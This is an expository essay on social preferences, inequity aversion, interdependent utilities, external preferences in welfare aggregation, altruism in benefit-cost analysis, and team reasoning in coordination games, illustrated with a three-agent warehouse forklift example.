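| Borrow B's forklift | **10** | 13 | 4.05 |
| Share one forklift | 5 | **17** | 4.2 |

A thus chooses a different option under selfishness, maximizing the sum, and inequity aversion, so an instruction to add social concern to A's utility function does not specify which rule to use.

The inequity-averse A rejects sharing because B would do better than A. It would even destroy B's extra 2 points if it could do so without losing points itself, since it values payoffs of 5, 5 and 5 at 5. Fehr and Schmidt wanted to describe people, and a builder may have good reason not to copy this trait.

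Their function also explains why the same people can look selfish in a market. Suppose two players compete to accept an offer of 3%. If one expects the other to accept, refusing will not prevent the unequal outcome, so even someone who strongly dislikes inequality accepts. We can't infer from this that the players don't care about others.

In 2002, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a utility function without envy. It gives weight 1 − λ to the player's own payoff and weight λ to social welfare, measured as a mixture of the lowest payoff in the group and the total payoff. Sharing is best on both parts, with a lowest payoff of 5 and a total of 17. If the two parts count equally, A shares when λ is above about 0.53 and otherwise borrows. The lowest payoff is distinct from the degree of inequality, since keeping and sharing have equally large gaps between the agents' payoffs, but sharing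 leaves the worst-off agent better off.

Charness and Rabin tested these motives on roughly 220 students. Given a choice between 400 each and 400 for themselves with 750 for another person, 69% chose the unequal split. Half still chose it when it reduced their own payoff to 375. An aversion to having less than the other person would have favored the equal split in both tasks. Fehr and Charness report that later experiments with economics and business students also found much concern for the total payoff, but that people who had not studied economics put considerably more weight on equality.

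### How people weigh others' payoffs

A utility function can represent unselfish choices only if they are consistent. James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether they are in *Giving According to GARP* (2002). GARP is a consistency condition from the theory of consumer demand. Their 176 participants divided tokens between themselves and another person several times. The value of a token to each person changed between decisions, so giving the other person a dollar cost the participant more in some decisions than in others. A participant would violate GARP by, for example, choosing one division when a second was available, and later choosing the second when the first was available with money to spare. About nine in ten participants never violated it.

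The subjects were consistent in different ways. Nearly half came closest to selfishness, about three in ten to equal payoffs, and somewhat more than a fifth to giving the tokens to whoever got more from them. So for most people, some utility function fits their choices about giving, but no single function fits everyone.

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk had Swiss students make many choices between divisions of money and repeated the experiment months later. They found three types of people. Strong altruists, roughly 40% of the sample, gave others' payoffs substantial weight, and moderate altruists, about half, gave them a small weight. The remaining tenth or so disliked having less than others and were otherwise selfish. No purely selfish type appeared, and people mostly stayed in their type over time.

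Other methods give different proportions. In Rudolf Kerschbamer's test, participants choose repeatedly between an equal division and an unequal one, which puts them ahead in some choices and behind in others. Their choices show whether they value the other person's payoff positively, negatively or not at all in each position. Other studies use an algorithm to find clusters in similar data without fixing the number of clusters in advance. The ranges below come from the studies that Fehr and Charness collect.

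| Studies | Altruistic | Inequality averse | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerschbamer's test, five student samples | 28–50% | 7–12% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| Kerschbamer's test, four samples of the general population | 12–47% | 23–68% | 8–14% | 5–20% |
| Clustering, three samples of the general population | 30–34% | 37–51% | no separate cluster | 15–33% |

Students are more often selfish and much less often averse to inequality than other people, so they are a poor guide to the general population. Estimates also depend on the method used. Kerschbamer's test classed 23% of one large Danish sample as inequality averse, while clustering classed 37% of another that way. Still, Fehr and Charness conclude that most people have some social preferences and that predominantly selfish people are a minority.

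They also report a meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, who pooled 297 estimates from 41 articles. Mean envy was 0.53 and mean guilt was 0.33. In dictator games, mean envy was 0.27 and mean guilt was 0.39. In strategic games, where players may see each other as opponents, mean envy was 0.73 and mean guilt was 0.21.

In the warehouse example, the overall means give A a utility of 7.2 from borrowing, 5.3 from keeping and 4.5 from sharing. An agent with average human preferences would therefore borrow B's forklift. A switches from borrowing to using its own equipment only when its guilt exceeds about 0.62, so the values of 0.8 and 0.7 used earlier describe someone who feels unusually strong guilt about being ahead.

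However, such averages can mislead. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, anyone with a guilt parameter below 0.5 gives nothing in a two-player dictator game, and anyone above 0.5 gives half. A dictator with the mean guilt parameter would therefore give nothing, but real dictators give about a fifth on average. They are a mixture of people, and the average parameters describe hardly any of them.

### Choosing on behalf of others

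In all these experiments, participants had their own money at stake. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) removed self-interest to study how people think a decision-maker should combine the interests of others. One application is assistive robots. Online participants played a hotel manager who had to serve a single drink to two guests. For each of 20 tables, they saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, then chose one.

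In one table, the first drink gave the guests the most equal enjoyment. The second gave the less happy guest the most enjoyment (5 points), the third had the highest total (15 points), and the fourth gave one guest the greatest enjoyment. Because a single choice is often consistent with several of these aims, Gates and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all of a participant's choices together.

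Helping the worse-off guest explained the choices best. This held whether the manager was a person or a robot and whether the guests were friends or strangers, with about 35 participants in each version. When other participants chose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests, they seemed to keep a running total and help whichever guest was worse off overall.

The pattern weakened when participants heard that they were one of the two guests but not which one. In a single set of weights fitted to everyone's choices, the weight on the worse-off guest fell from 1 to 0.52, and the weight on the total rose from 0 to 0.48. Harsanyi had used the same device in another argument for utilitarianism, in which a rational observer with an equal chance of being anyone prefers the highest sum of utilities. The shift towards the total favours his argument, but the remaining concern for the worse-off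 guest is harder to interpret, since a participant who dislikes risk might choose the same drinks out of caution.

People sometimes prefer an equal division even when another would leave everyone better off, including the person with the least. Gates and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, in which participants divided four items among three people. They preferred a division worth 45 to each person over one worth 48, 60 and 52. A weighted sum of these values with positive weights cannot rank the equal division higher. Gates and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of adding up so many combinations contributed to the result.

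### When payoffs are not enough

All the functions so far take only payoffs as inputs, but people also care how the payoffs came about. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues randomly assigned participants a rate of return that would either double or quadruple their money, let them invest, and then had pairs divide their joint proceeds. Suppose one person turns an investment of 100 into 400 at the higher rate, and another turns 300 into 600 at the lower rate. A strict egalitarian gives the first person 500. Someone who rewards investment but ignores luck gives her 250, and someone who thinks people should keep what they produce gives her 400.

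In the original 2007 study, Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of participants held the first view, 38.1% the second and 18.4% the third. Fehr and Charness conclude that a person who doesn't share may care about fairness and think that sharing would be unfair. In the warehouse example, the payoffs alone do not show that the forklift belongs to B.

We could address this difficulty by adding investments or ownership to the description of the outcome. Experiments that change only the available options are harder to accommodate. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List gave dictators and recipients $5 each, and gave the dictators another $5 to divide. About 70% of the dictators gave something. When other dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, about 35% gave, and when they could take all $5, about 10% did. Nicholas Bardsley found in *Dictator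 Game Giving* (2008) that the option of taking could likewise lead dictators to take money instead of giving it.

Someone who gives $2 in the first version ends with $8 and leaves the recipient with $7. She evidently prefers this to keeping everything, which would leave them with $10 and $5. If her utility depends only on payoffs, she might take a dollar when that option is added, but she won't switch to neither giving nor taking, because she still prefers giving $2 to that. Yet many of List's dictators who could take a dollar neither gave nor took.

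In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang varied what dictators knew about the other person's payoff. In the plain version, a dictator could choose either $6 for herself and $1 for the other person, or $5 for each. About three quarters chose $5 each. In the second version, she still chose between $6 and $5 for herself, but she didn't know which choice gave the other person $5 and which gave $1. Both possibilities were equally likely, and she could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half of the dictators didn't click. When the payoffs were in fact the same as in the plain version, fewer than four in ten dictators chose $5 each.

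Anyone who cares about payoffs and prefers $5 each to $6 for herself and $1 for the other person should welcome free information. If she looks, she has an even chance of ending with (5, 5) or (6, 5). If she takes the $6 without looking, she has an even chance of (6, 1) or (6, 5). Whatever weight she gives the other person's payoff, looking is therefore better by half the difference between U(5, 5) and U(6, 1).

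One explanation is that some people give in order to think well of themselves, and that not knowing lets them keep the money and still think well of themselves. Fehr and Charness treat such concerns with self-image separately from preferences over payoffs. A utility function can include them, but only if it assigns different utilities to two outcomes with identical payoffs, depending on whether the dictator looked.

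## Counting the same welfare twice when people care about each other

In the utility functions above, A cares about B's and C's payoffs. But people who are fond of someone usually want that person to be happy, and that person's happiness may depend on how others are doing. For example, parents are happy when their daughter is happy, and their happiness adds to hers. A's utility then depends on B's utility, which may depend on A's.

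### Solving for utilities that depend on each other

Suppose two agents have payoffs of 10 and 0, and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's utility. Their utilities must satisfy

U₁ = 10 + 0.5 × U₂ and U₂ = 0 + 0.5 × U₁.

Substituting U₂ into the equation for U₁ gives U₁ = 10 + 0.25 × U₁, so U₁ is about 13.3 and U₂ about 6.7. Adding the effects round by round gives the same numbers. The first agent's payoff of 10 adds 5 to the second agent's utility, which adds 2.5 to the first's, which adds 1.25 to the second's, and so on. The two utilities add up to 20, although the payoffs add up to 10.

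For larger groups, list the payoffs in a column u and the utilities in a column U. Put the weights in a square matrix M, where the entry in row i and column j is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's utility. The diagonal entries are zero. Then

U = u + MU, and therefore U = (I − M)⁻¹u,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In rounds, the solution is u + Mu + M²u + …, where Mu is each agent's concern for the payoffs of others, M²u is the concern that this concern produces, and so on.

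The rounds add up to a finite total, whatever the payoffs, only if they eventually shrink, which happens when the *spectral radius* of M (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which each round grows or shrinks in the long run.

For two agents who put weights a and b on each other, the spectral radius is √(ab). If both weights are 1, the equations in the example become U₁ = 10 + U₂ and U₂ = U₁, which have no solution. If both weights are 2, the solution is U₁ ≈ −3.3 and U₂ ≈ −6.7, so a gain of 10 for one agent would make both worse off, even though they care about each other.

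In a larger group, the weights must be smaller. If n agents all put the same weight on one another, the spectral radius is n − 1 times that weight. It must stay below 1, so a weight of 0.5 works for two agents but not for three. An agent can still put a large weight on someone who doesn't care about them, directly or through others, because there is no feedback loop to amplify the effect.

*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study when equations of this kind determine a unique utility function for each person over allocations of goods. In the simplest case, I − M has a dominant diagonal if the weights each agent puts on all the others add up to less than 1, which is the weight it puts on its own payoff. This condition is enough for a sensible solution when nobody wishes anyone harm.

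### One agent's choice and the group's total

The feedback between two agents does not affect how either of them ranks the options. In the example, U₁ = (u₁ + 0.5 × u₂)/0.75. Dividing by 0.75 scales every option's utility by the same factor, so the first agent chooses as if it put a weight of 0.5 on the other's payoff.

With three agents, one agent's choice can depend on whom the others care about. Suppose A puts a weight of 0.6 on C's utility and none on B's. If C cares only about its own payoff, A's utility is 8.4 from keeping to its own equipment, 11.8 from borrowing and 8 from sharing, so A borrows. If C cares as much about B as about itself, the figures become 10.8, 11.8 and 12.2, so A shares. A does this because it wants C to be happy, and C will be unhappy if B loses a day's work. This is not an error, because A's utility describes what A wants and nobody is adding it to anyone else's.

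Suppose a manager chooses for all three agents by adding up their utilities. If each agent puts a weight of 0.25 on each of the others, every total doubles, from 14, 13 and 17 to 28, 26 and 34, and sharing still comes first. In general, equal mutual concern multiplies every total by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This also holds when concern isn't mutual, as long as every agent *receives* the same total concern. For example, A could care only about B, B only about C, and C only about A, with equal weights.

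Uneven concern can change the ranking. Suppose C puts a weight of 1 on A's utility, and A and B care only about their own payoffs.

| Option | A's utility | B's utility | C's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to its own equipment | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Borrow B's forklift | 10 | 0 | 13 | **23** |
| Share one forklift | 5 | 7 | 10 | 22 |

Borrowing now has the highest total. These are the same totals we got earlier by doubling A's numbers, because C's affection for A makes A's payoff count twice. B's payoff counts only once because no one else cares about B. Borrowing overtakes sharing once C's weight on A exceeds 0.8.

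Whether the manager has made a mistake depends on what the utilities measure. If they measure pleasure and C is delighted when A does well, C's delight is an additional pleasure that the sum should include. If they are supposed to measure how well each agent's own work goes, the manager has counted A's work twice. The manager has also counted it twice if C's concern is a commitment in Sen's sense, since C might then support A without feeling any better.

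Double counting can occur even when people do not care about each other. A measure of joint benefit can include the agent's own gain twice, and several agents can each get full credit for a gain they produced together.

### Dworkin and Hart on external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that political decisions often contain this kind of error. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished a person's *personal preferences*, about what they themselves do or get, from their *external preferences*, about what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he argued that decision-makers should avoid double counting by respecting personal preferences and ignoring external ones.

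In Dworkin's example, one person wants a swimming pool for his own use, and neighbours who don't swim support him. If a utilitarian calculation counts the neighbours' support, it gives the swimmer's wish extra weight because other people favour it. Dworkin held that this fails to treat people as equals, and that the only defensible utilitarianism counts personal preferences alone.

Personal and external preferences are hard to separate in practice. If a white applicant wants a law school to exclude black applicants because this improves his own chances of admission, Dworkin classes the preference as personal. But if someone prefers the company of white people out of prejudice against black people, Dworkin classes the preference as external, because the prejudice it depends on is itself an external preference. No one can tell from a vote which preferences lie behind it. Dworkin therefore wanted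 rights to protect any liberty that external preferences were likely to defeat.

H. L. A. Hart replied in a 1979 essay, "Between Utility and Rights", which appears in Nino's collection *Rights* (1992). Hart wrote that real double counting would mean counting a Brahmin's vote twice and an Untouchable's once. The swimmer and his neighbour each have one preference, and each preference counts once. Leaving out the neighbour's preference would be "undercounting", which Hart thought was presumably just as bad.

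Hart also considered England's 1967 reform of its law against homosexual acts. The support of heterosexual liberals, who had nothing to gain personally, may well have decided the outcome. Hart asked how the defeated opponents could complain that counting this support had treated anyone unequally.

The warehouse example shows why Hart's and Dworkin's arguments are both appealing. If the agents vote on the three options and care only about their own payoffs, A votes to borrow while B and C vote to share. If C cares fully about A, C votes to borrow, and borrowing wins two to one. C has one vote in each case, so Hart is right that nobody counts twice. But C must give up its own interest in sharing to support A. When the manager adds utilities, C gives up nothing, because A's payoff is added to C's own. Dworkin's charge is therefore stronger against an unrestricted sum of utilities than against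 a vote.

Hart argued separately that hostile preferences don't even appear to involve double counting, because people who want to deny others a liberty aren't adding their support to anyone's personal wish. He took Dworkin's real complaint to be that denying a liberty because of such preferences treats the victims as inferior. Hart answered that losing a fair vote may mean only that the losing side is too small for now and can try to persuade others.

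Hart accepted that a prejudiced majority can give a minority no fair chance to be heard, but he thought the wrong lay in what the majority wants and does. In his view, a preference is not objectionable merely because it is about other people. He also found it paradoxical that, on Dworkin's argument, people would have fewer rights as their society became more tolerant, because there would be fewer hostile preferences to guard against.

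### Malice and the laundering of preferences

Summing utilities can give weight to malice, as well as extra weight to people whom others care about. Suppose C subtracts B's utility from its own payoff, and A and B again care only about themselves. C's utilities are then 0 for keeping, 3 for borrowing and −2 for sharing. The totals become 10, 13 and 10, so borrowing ranks first because C gains utility from B's lost day.

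Harsanyi wanted to leave sadistic preferences out of the sum. Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* quotes Harsanyi's argument that we care about satisfying other people's preferences only because of human sympathy, and that sympathy can't require us to help sadists cause needless suffering, even if there are a great many sadists and each would get a great deal of utility. Sadists still take part in the decision, and their other preferences count.

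Harsanyi's argument excludes C's malice towards B but not C's affection for A, because affection is not unsympathetic. Anyone who wants to exclude the affection too needs something like Dworkin's objection that counting it gives A more than an equal share of influence.

Goodin calls the removal of objectionable preferences *laundering*. It filters the inputs to a decision, so that some preferences never enter the calculation. The more familiar method of giving people rights usually filters the outputs, by ruling out certain policies however many people want them. Goodin prefers to start with laundering because he thinks a state already shows disrespect when it counts a wish to humiliate someone, even if a right later prevents the humiliation.

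A utilitarian who discards preferences seems to be abandoning the principle that preferences decide. Goodin answers that a person's other preferences often justify the laundering:

- People sometimes choose in ignorance, so a choice can misrepresent what they want.
- They may agree to give up meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same.
- They may have a preference that they wish they did not have.
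- Their deeper preferences may imply that they should set another one aside, even if they have not noticed the conflict.

Goodin applies the last of these to sadists, adapting Jon Elster's reading of Hegel on masters and slaves. Sadists get satisfaction from humiliating a person only if the victim has a kind of dignity that a dog lacks. They therefore need others to acknowledge the victim's dignity, so a government that protects it serves one of the sadists' own preferences. The argument is ingenious but seems too convenient, because a sadist may need the victim to have dignity to lose without wanting the government to protect it.

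Goodin's fifth ground is Harsanyi's argument, which relies on the reasons for adding up preferences in the first place. He accepts that these grounds may not justify as much laundering as we want, and that we may then need ideals that don't come from anyone's preferences.

Goodin also thinks that people launder their own preferences when they decide together. Observers of village meetings in Thailand found that people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that they cared more about the good of the community as discussion went on. In a large election, a single vote almost never decides the result, so a selfish person has little reason to cast one. Goodin suggests that people vote largely to take a moral stand, which would explain why American voters seem to reward governments more for a strong national economy than for improvements in their own finances.

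If Goodin is right, Dworkin's purified calculation could not rely on votes. Many of the preferences people express at the polls concern what others should get, and voters tend to hold back the personal preferences that Dworkin wanted to count.

### Altruism in benefit-cost analysis

Economists face the same problem when they decide whether a public project is worth its cost. They often ask people how much they would pay for the project, and the answers can include concern for others. In one survey, W. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Anne Forrest asked residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a health risk. On average, respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. The answers were hypothetical, but if they are roughly right, the value of a project depends heavily on whether analysts count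 altruism.

Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, illustrates the difficulty with two flatmates, Alice and Bob, who can rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. It has a study worth $100 a month to Alice and a lounge worth $100 a month to Bob. Neither would use the other's room, but each would pay $50 a month for the other to have one. The monthly benefits are $300 if we count these altruistic values and $200 if we don't.

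If Alice and Bob take the apartment and split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and so loses $25. Alice also gives Bob's loss half weight, which adds $12.50 to her own. Both are therefore worse off, although the benefits of $300 seemed to exceed the extra rent of $250.

The mistake is to count Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but leave out her regret at his rent. Counting both raises the benefits and costs by half, to $300 and $375. Because both grow by the same factor, the decision does not change, as in the warehouse example with equal mutual concern. An analyst can get the same answer more easily by comparing the private benefits of $200 with the rent of $250.

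Bergstrom generalises this to what he calls *pure altruism*. A pure altruist judges how well other people are doing by those people's own private preferences, and is never worse off because they are better off. If the private values of a project add up to more than its cost, it is possible to cover the cost by charging each person less than the project is worth to them privately. Everyone then gains privately, and nobody is worse off because of the others' gains, so nobody has a reason to object.

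The same reasoning helps with the warehouse if the agents can transfer payoffs to one another. If they share the forklift and B gives 6 of its points to A, the payoffs become 11, 1 and 5, so all three agents do better than the 10, 0 and 3 they get from borrowing. C prefers this arrangement even if it cares fully about A, because A gains too. But the earlier totals ranked borrowing above sharing because they counted A's payoff again through C's concern for A, and the manager might have chosen borrowing without considering a transfer.

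Without such a transfer, A loses by sharing, and the manager must weigh A's loss against what B and C gain. Bergstrom says that benefit-cost analysis isn't enough for this judgement without instructions on how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. So his result doesn't settle which utilities a manager should add up when some agents must lose.

Some projects can also benefit everyone even though they fail the private test. Suppose Alice would give up $100 so that Bob could have a lounge worth $80 to him. The project fails because it costs more than its private value, but both may be better off if Alice pays for it. She would do even better to give Bob the $100. Bergstrom therefore considers situations in which no redistribution of money alone could benefit everyone. In those situations, large projects can still fail the private test and benefit everyone, but under standard assumptions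 about preferences and costs, the test shows whether to have more or less of a public good.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the private value of a little more parkland is less than its cost. A small reduction in parkland would then save enough money to compensate everyone for the loss, with some left over. If an increase could also make everyone better off, we could mix the reduction and the increase so that the amount of parkland stayed the same. Transfers of money alone would then make everyone better off, which we assumed was impossible.

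*Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (Milgrom 1993) defends counting only private values. Bergstrom reports that Michael Hanemann objected that a valuation is as legitimate when it comes from altruism as from any other motive, which resembles Hart's reply to Dworkin. But Alice and Bob's altruism is as real when they turn down the apartment as when they take it, and turning it down is better for both of them by their own altruistic standards. Hanemann's objection gives no reason to count a project's altruistic benefits and ignore its altruistic costs.

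### Concern that does not follow the other's preferences

The result changes if Alice and Bob's concern is *paternalistic*, meaning that each cares about some particular thing the other has, whatever the other would prefer. Suppose Alice thinks Bob should have a lounge, values this at $50, and doesn't care what he pays for it. Bob feels the same way about her study. Each now pays $125 for a benefit of $150, so both are $25 better off by their own standards. The correct total is $300, and they should take the apartment.

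The two cases involve the same rooms, rent and willingness to pay, but differ in whether Alice's concern for Bob extends to his money. When Bergstrom published the article in 2006, its abstract therefore limited the argument for private valuations to concern that respects other people's private preferences.

Concern about safety is often paternalistic. For example, someone may want strangers to drive safer cars without caring what the cars cost them. Michael Jones-Lee showed that when people care about others' safety this way, the right value for a safety project lies between the sum of people's private values and the sum that also includes the full value they place on others' safety. He also found a form of paternalism for which private values alone are still correct, so knowing that a concern is paternalistic isn't enough to decide how to count it.

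Survey designers must therefore find out what kind of concern respondents have. Bergstrom suggests asking Alice and Bob what the larger apartment is worth to each of them, ignoring any benefit to the other. This would be harder when asking how much a household would pay to increase the number of whooping cranes, since many people value the birds without expecting to see one.

Respondents might think the question is about a rescue that depends on their money alone, or about the largest tax they would accept if everyone like them had to pay it too. Bergstrom expects altruistic people to name a much larger sum in the first case, and argues that benefit-cost analysis needs the answer to the second. Thomas Stevens and his colleagues followed up with people who had said they would pay to restore animal populations. About 40% said they would pay because they wanted to do their fair share. Others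 said they would enjoy knowing that the animals existed or that they had contributed to a good cause.

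## Cases that no reweighting of utilities settles

People who pay because they want to do their fair share are thinking about what a group does together, which is hard to express as a weight on someone else's payoff. A weight is often enough, though. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, players who care only about the total payoff cooperate, and so do players who care somewhat more about their own payoff. If a player puts a weight of w on her own payoff and 1 − w on the other's, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5w. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5(1 − w) and defecting is worth 1. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases when w is below 0.6.

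Weights help here because the players' interests conflict, and concern for the other player reduces that conflict. But two players can want exactly the same outcome and still have no reason, under the expected-utility rule, to do what would bring it about.

### The Hi-Lo game

In the Hi-Lo game, two players who can't communicate each choose High or Low. They get something only if their choices match, and both get more if they match on High.

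| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson give a version with moral stakes. Two children are in one room of a burning building and a third is in another. Two neighbours arrive from opposite sides and can save the children in a room only if both go there. It seems obvious that they should go to the room with two children.

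The expected-utility rule doesn't recommend choosing High on its own. If the other player chooses High with probability q, High has an expected utility of 2q and Low has 1 − q, so High is better only when q is above 1/3. A player therefore needs a reason to expect the other to choose High, who needs a reason to expect the same of her, and so on without end. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are *Nash equilibria*, combinations of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

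Adding concern for the other player does not settle the Hi-Lo game. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, work through the case of a player who puts 0.6 on her own payoff and 0.4 on the other's. When both choose High, her utility is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2, the same as her own payoff. Any other pair of weights that add up to 1 gives the same result, because the two payoffs are equal in every cell. A plain sum doubles all the numbers, which still leaves a Hi-Lo game. Fehr and Schmidt's function leaves the numbers unchanged, since neither player is ever ahead of the other.

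Colman and colleagues object to stopping the regress by assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose High or Low, which makes High worth 1 and Low 0.5. They point out that game theory assumes that each player is rational and knows that the other is too. If the argument were sound, the other player would also follow it and choose High for certain, which contradicts the even odds. Blomberg and Petersson doubt that treating the even odds as a first guess and then revising it makes the choice rational, even if people do reason this way.

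Assigning even odds to the other player's choices can also lead both players to a worse outcome. In one of Blomberg and Petersson's examples, two hunters get 3 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes for hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. At even odds, hunting the stag has an expected utility of 1.5 and hunting hare has 2, so both hunt hare.

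Another suggestion is that players choose High because it stands out. Blomberg and Petersson answer that Low also stands out, as the worse of the two equilibria. A tendency to choose an option that stands out might explain what people do, but not why High is the right choice.

### Regan's co-operative utilitarianism

Moral philosophers have found the same difficulty among agents who care only about the total. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, the world's value is 10. If neither pushes, it is 6, and if only one pushes, it is 0.

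According to act-utilitarianism, an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each has acted rightly, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0, but the result is 4 below the best they could have achieved together. Both would also have acted rightly if both had pushed. Regan calls the theory *indeterminate* for this reason, and suspects that taxpaying, voting and saving resources in a shortage often have a similar structure.

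The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational, well-meaning agents who know they are on the same side will choose the best combination of acts even if they act separately. Regan doesn't deny that they should, but he argues that the act-utilitarian principle doesn't explain why, since under that principle whether Whiff acts rightly depends on what Poof actually does, however foolish that is.

Whiff and Poof cannot rely on the symmetry of their situation either. Regan changes the values to 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. Agents who reason that they must do the same thing will both push and get 3, when they could have had 4.

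Regan thinks a good utilitarian theory should meet two demands. Anyone who follows it should do as much good as possible in their own circumstances, and if everyone follows it, the group should do as much good as possible. Act-utilitarianism meets only the first. He also defines a stronger property, *adaptability*, which a theory has if those who follow it, however many they are, together do as much good as they can given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory can have this property if it only specifies which act each agent should perform.

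His *co-operative utilitarianism* therefore adds a procedure. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group will behave. If Poof is willing, both push, but if Poof is unwilling and doesn't push, Whiff is the only member of the group and shouldn't push either.

Roy Harrod had proposed something similar in the 1930s, which Jonathan Harrison dismissed as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan argues at length that the procedure is coherent, though it looks circular because Whiff's willingness to cooperate seems to depend on Poof's and vice versa. He concedes that finding out who is cooperating can have drawbacks that his definition of adaptability leaves out, but he considers the problem minor.

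### How team reasoning works

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed a related idea as part of a theory of rational choice. In *team reasoning*, a player goes through four steps:

1. She asks "What do we want?" instead of "What do I want?"
2. She compares whole combinations of actions, one for each member of the group, by how good they are for the group.
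3. If one combination is best, she identifies her own action in it.
4. She performs that action.

In Hi-Lo, the best combination is High for both players, so a team reasoner chooses High. She doesn't need to predict the other player's choice first, so she avoids the regress in which each player's choice depends on predicting the other's. If two combinations are equally good, team reasoning gives no answer. For example, two people who want to meet at either of two identical cafés need some other way to choose.

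Team reasoning also recommends cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that the group's payoff is the sum of the players' payoffs. In *Rationality and the Unit of Action*, Woodard (2011) distinguishes team reasoning from the usual argument for defecting by which cells of the payoff table a player compares. The usual argument holds the other player's choice fixed and compares two cells in the same row or column. A team reasoner compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which are in diagonally opposite cells.

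This differs from caring about the group, because a player who wants only what is best for both can still be stuck in Hi-Lo if she asks what she alone should do, as Whiff and Poof were.

A defender of expected utility could still write a utility function that produces the right choice by giving a player a bonus of more than 1 for choosing High, which makes High better for her even when the other player chooses Low. But this rewards an action rather than changing the weight on anyone's payoff, and whoever writes the function has to work out the group's best combination before knowing which action should get the bonus. Sugden would object for another reason. In a passage that appears in Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science's *The Autonomy Dilemma (Objection to Pacherie)*, he writes that a person's preferences are whatever she takes to be reasons for choosing, all things considered, not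 just her dispositions to choose. On that view, the bonus describes what a team reasoner does but leaves out her reason for doing it.

Woodard argues that an agent can have a reason to do something because it is part of a good pattern of action, even if the people involved share no goals and don't form any kind of group agent. In Woodard's view, this doesn't require the magical thinking that choosing High would make the other player choose High, because the agent's act is part of the good pattern whether or not it causes the rest of the pattern.

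The more serious worry is that cooperating can be reckless. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who does her part when the other player doesn't gets 0 instead of 1, and their total is higher only because the defector gets 5. In Hi-Lo, choosing High alone helps nobody. Regan's agents avoid this by first finding out who is cooperating. In one version of team reasoning from Gold and Sugden, a person's motivation to play her part depends on expecting the others to play theirs. Bacharach instead lets team reasoners allow for the chance that some members won't take part.

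To see how such an allowance can work in Hi-Lo, suppose each player reasons as a member of the team with probability p and otherwise chooses Low out of habit. If the team reasoners choose High, each player's expected payoff is 2p² + (1 − p)², because the players match on High when both reason as team members and on Low when neither does. If the team reasoners choose Low, everyone gets 1. High is therefore better for the group only when its members are reliable enough that p is above 2/3.

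### Experiments and rival explanations

Almost everyone who plays Hi-Lo in the laboratory chooses High. That agrees with team reasoning, but several other theories predict it too.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a principle of *payoff dominance*, under which players choose a Nash equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other. The principle gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but as Colman and colleagues note, it has to be added as a separate assumption because it doesn't follow from the assumption that each player maximises her own utility.

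*Cognitive hierarchy theory* assumes that people think a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player follows an impulse or picks at random. A level-1 player responds as well as possible to level-0 players, so in Hi-Lo she expects even odds and chooses High. Players at higher levels respond to those below them and also choose High. The earlier objection to even odds doesn't apply here, because these players don't assume that everyone else is as rational as they are. In *Focal Points Revisited* (2017), Bardsley and Ule note that a best response to random play might explain much of the data from coordination games and is a less exotic explanation than team reasoning.

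In *Explaining strategic coordination*, Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) consider another rival, strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which a player acts as if the other player could foresee her choice and respond to it. High would then bring her 2 and Low 1.

Under Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater's theory of *virtual bargaining*, players ask what they would agree to if they could talk, and then act as if they had agreed to it. This is similar to team reasoning but can lead to a different choice when the benefits are uneven. If one combination of actions gives two players 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 each, a team that adds up payoffs aims for the first, but the player who would get 1 might well refuse it in an imagined negotiation.

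To separate team reasoning from payoff dominance, Colman, Pulford and Rose used games with only one Nash equilibrium and a different outcome that both players preferred. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game of this type. Payoff dominance can't explain why anyone would aim for the outcome both prefer, because it only selects among equilibria.

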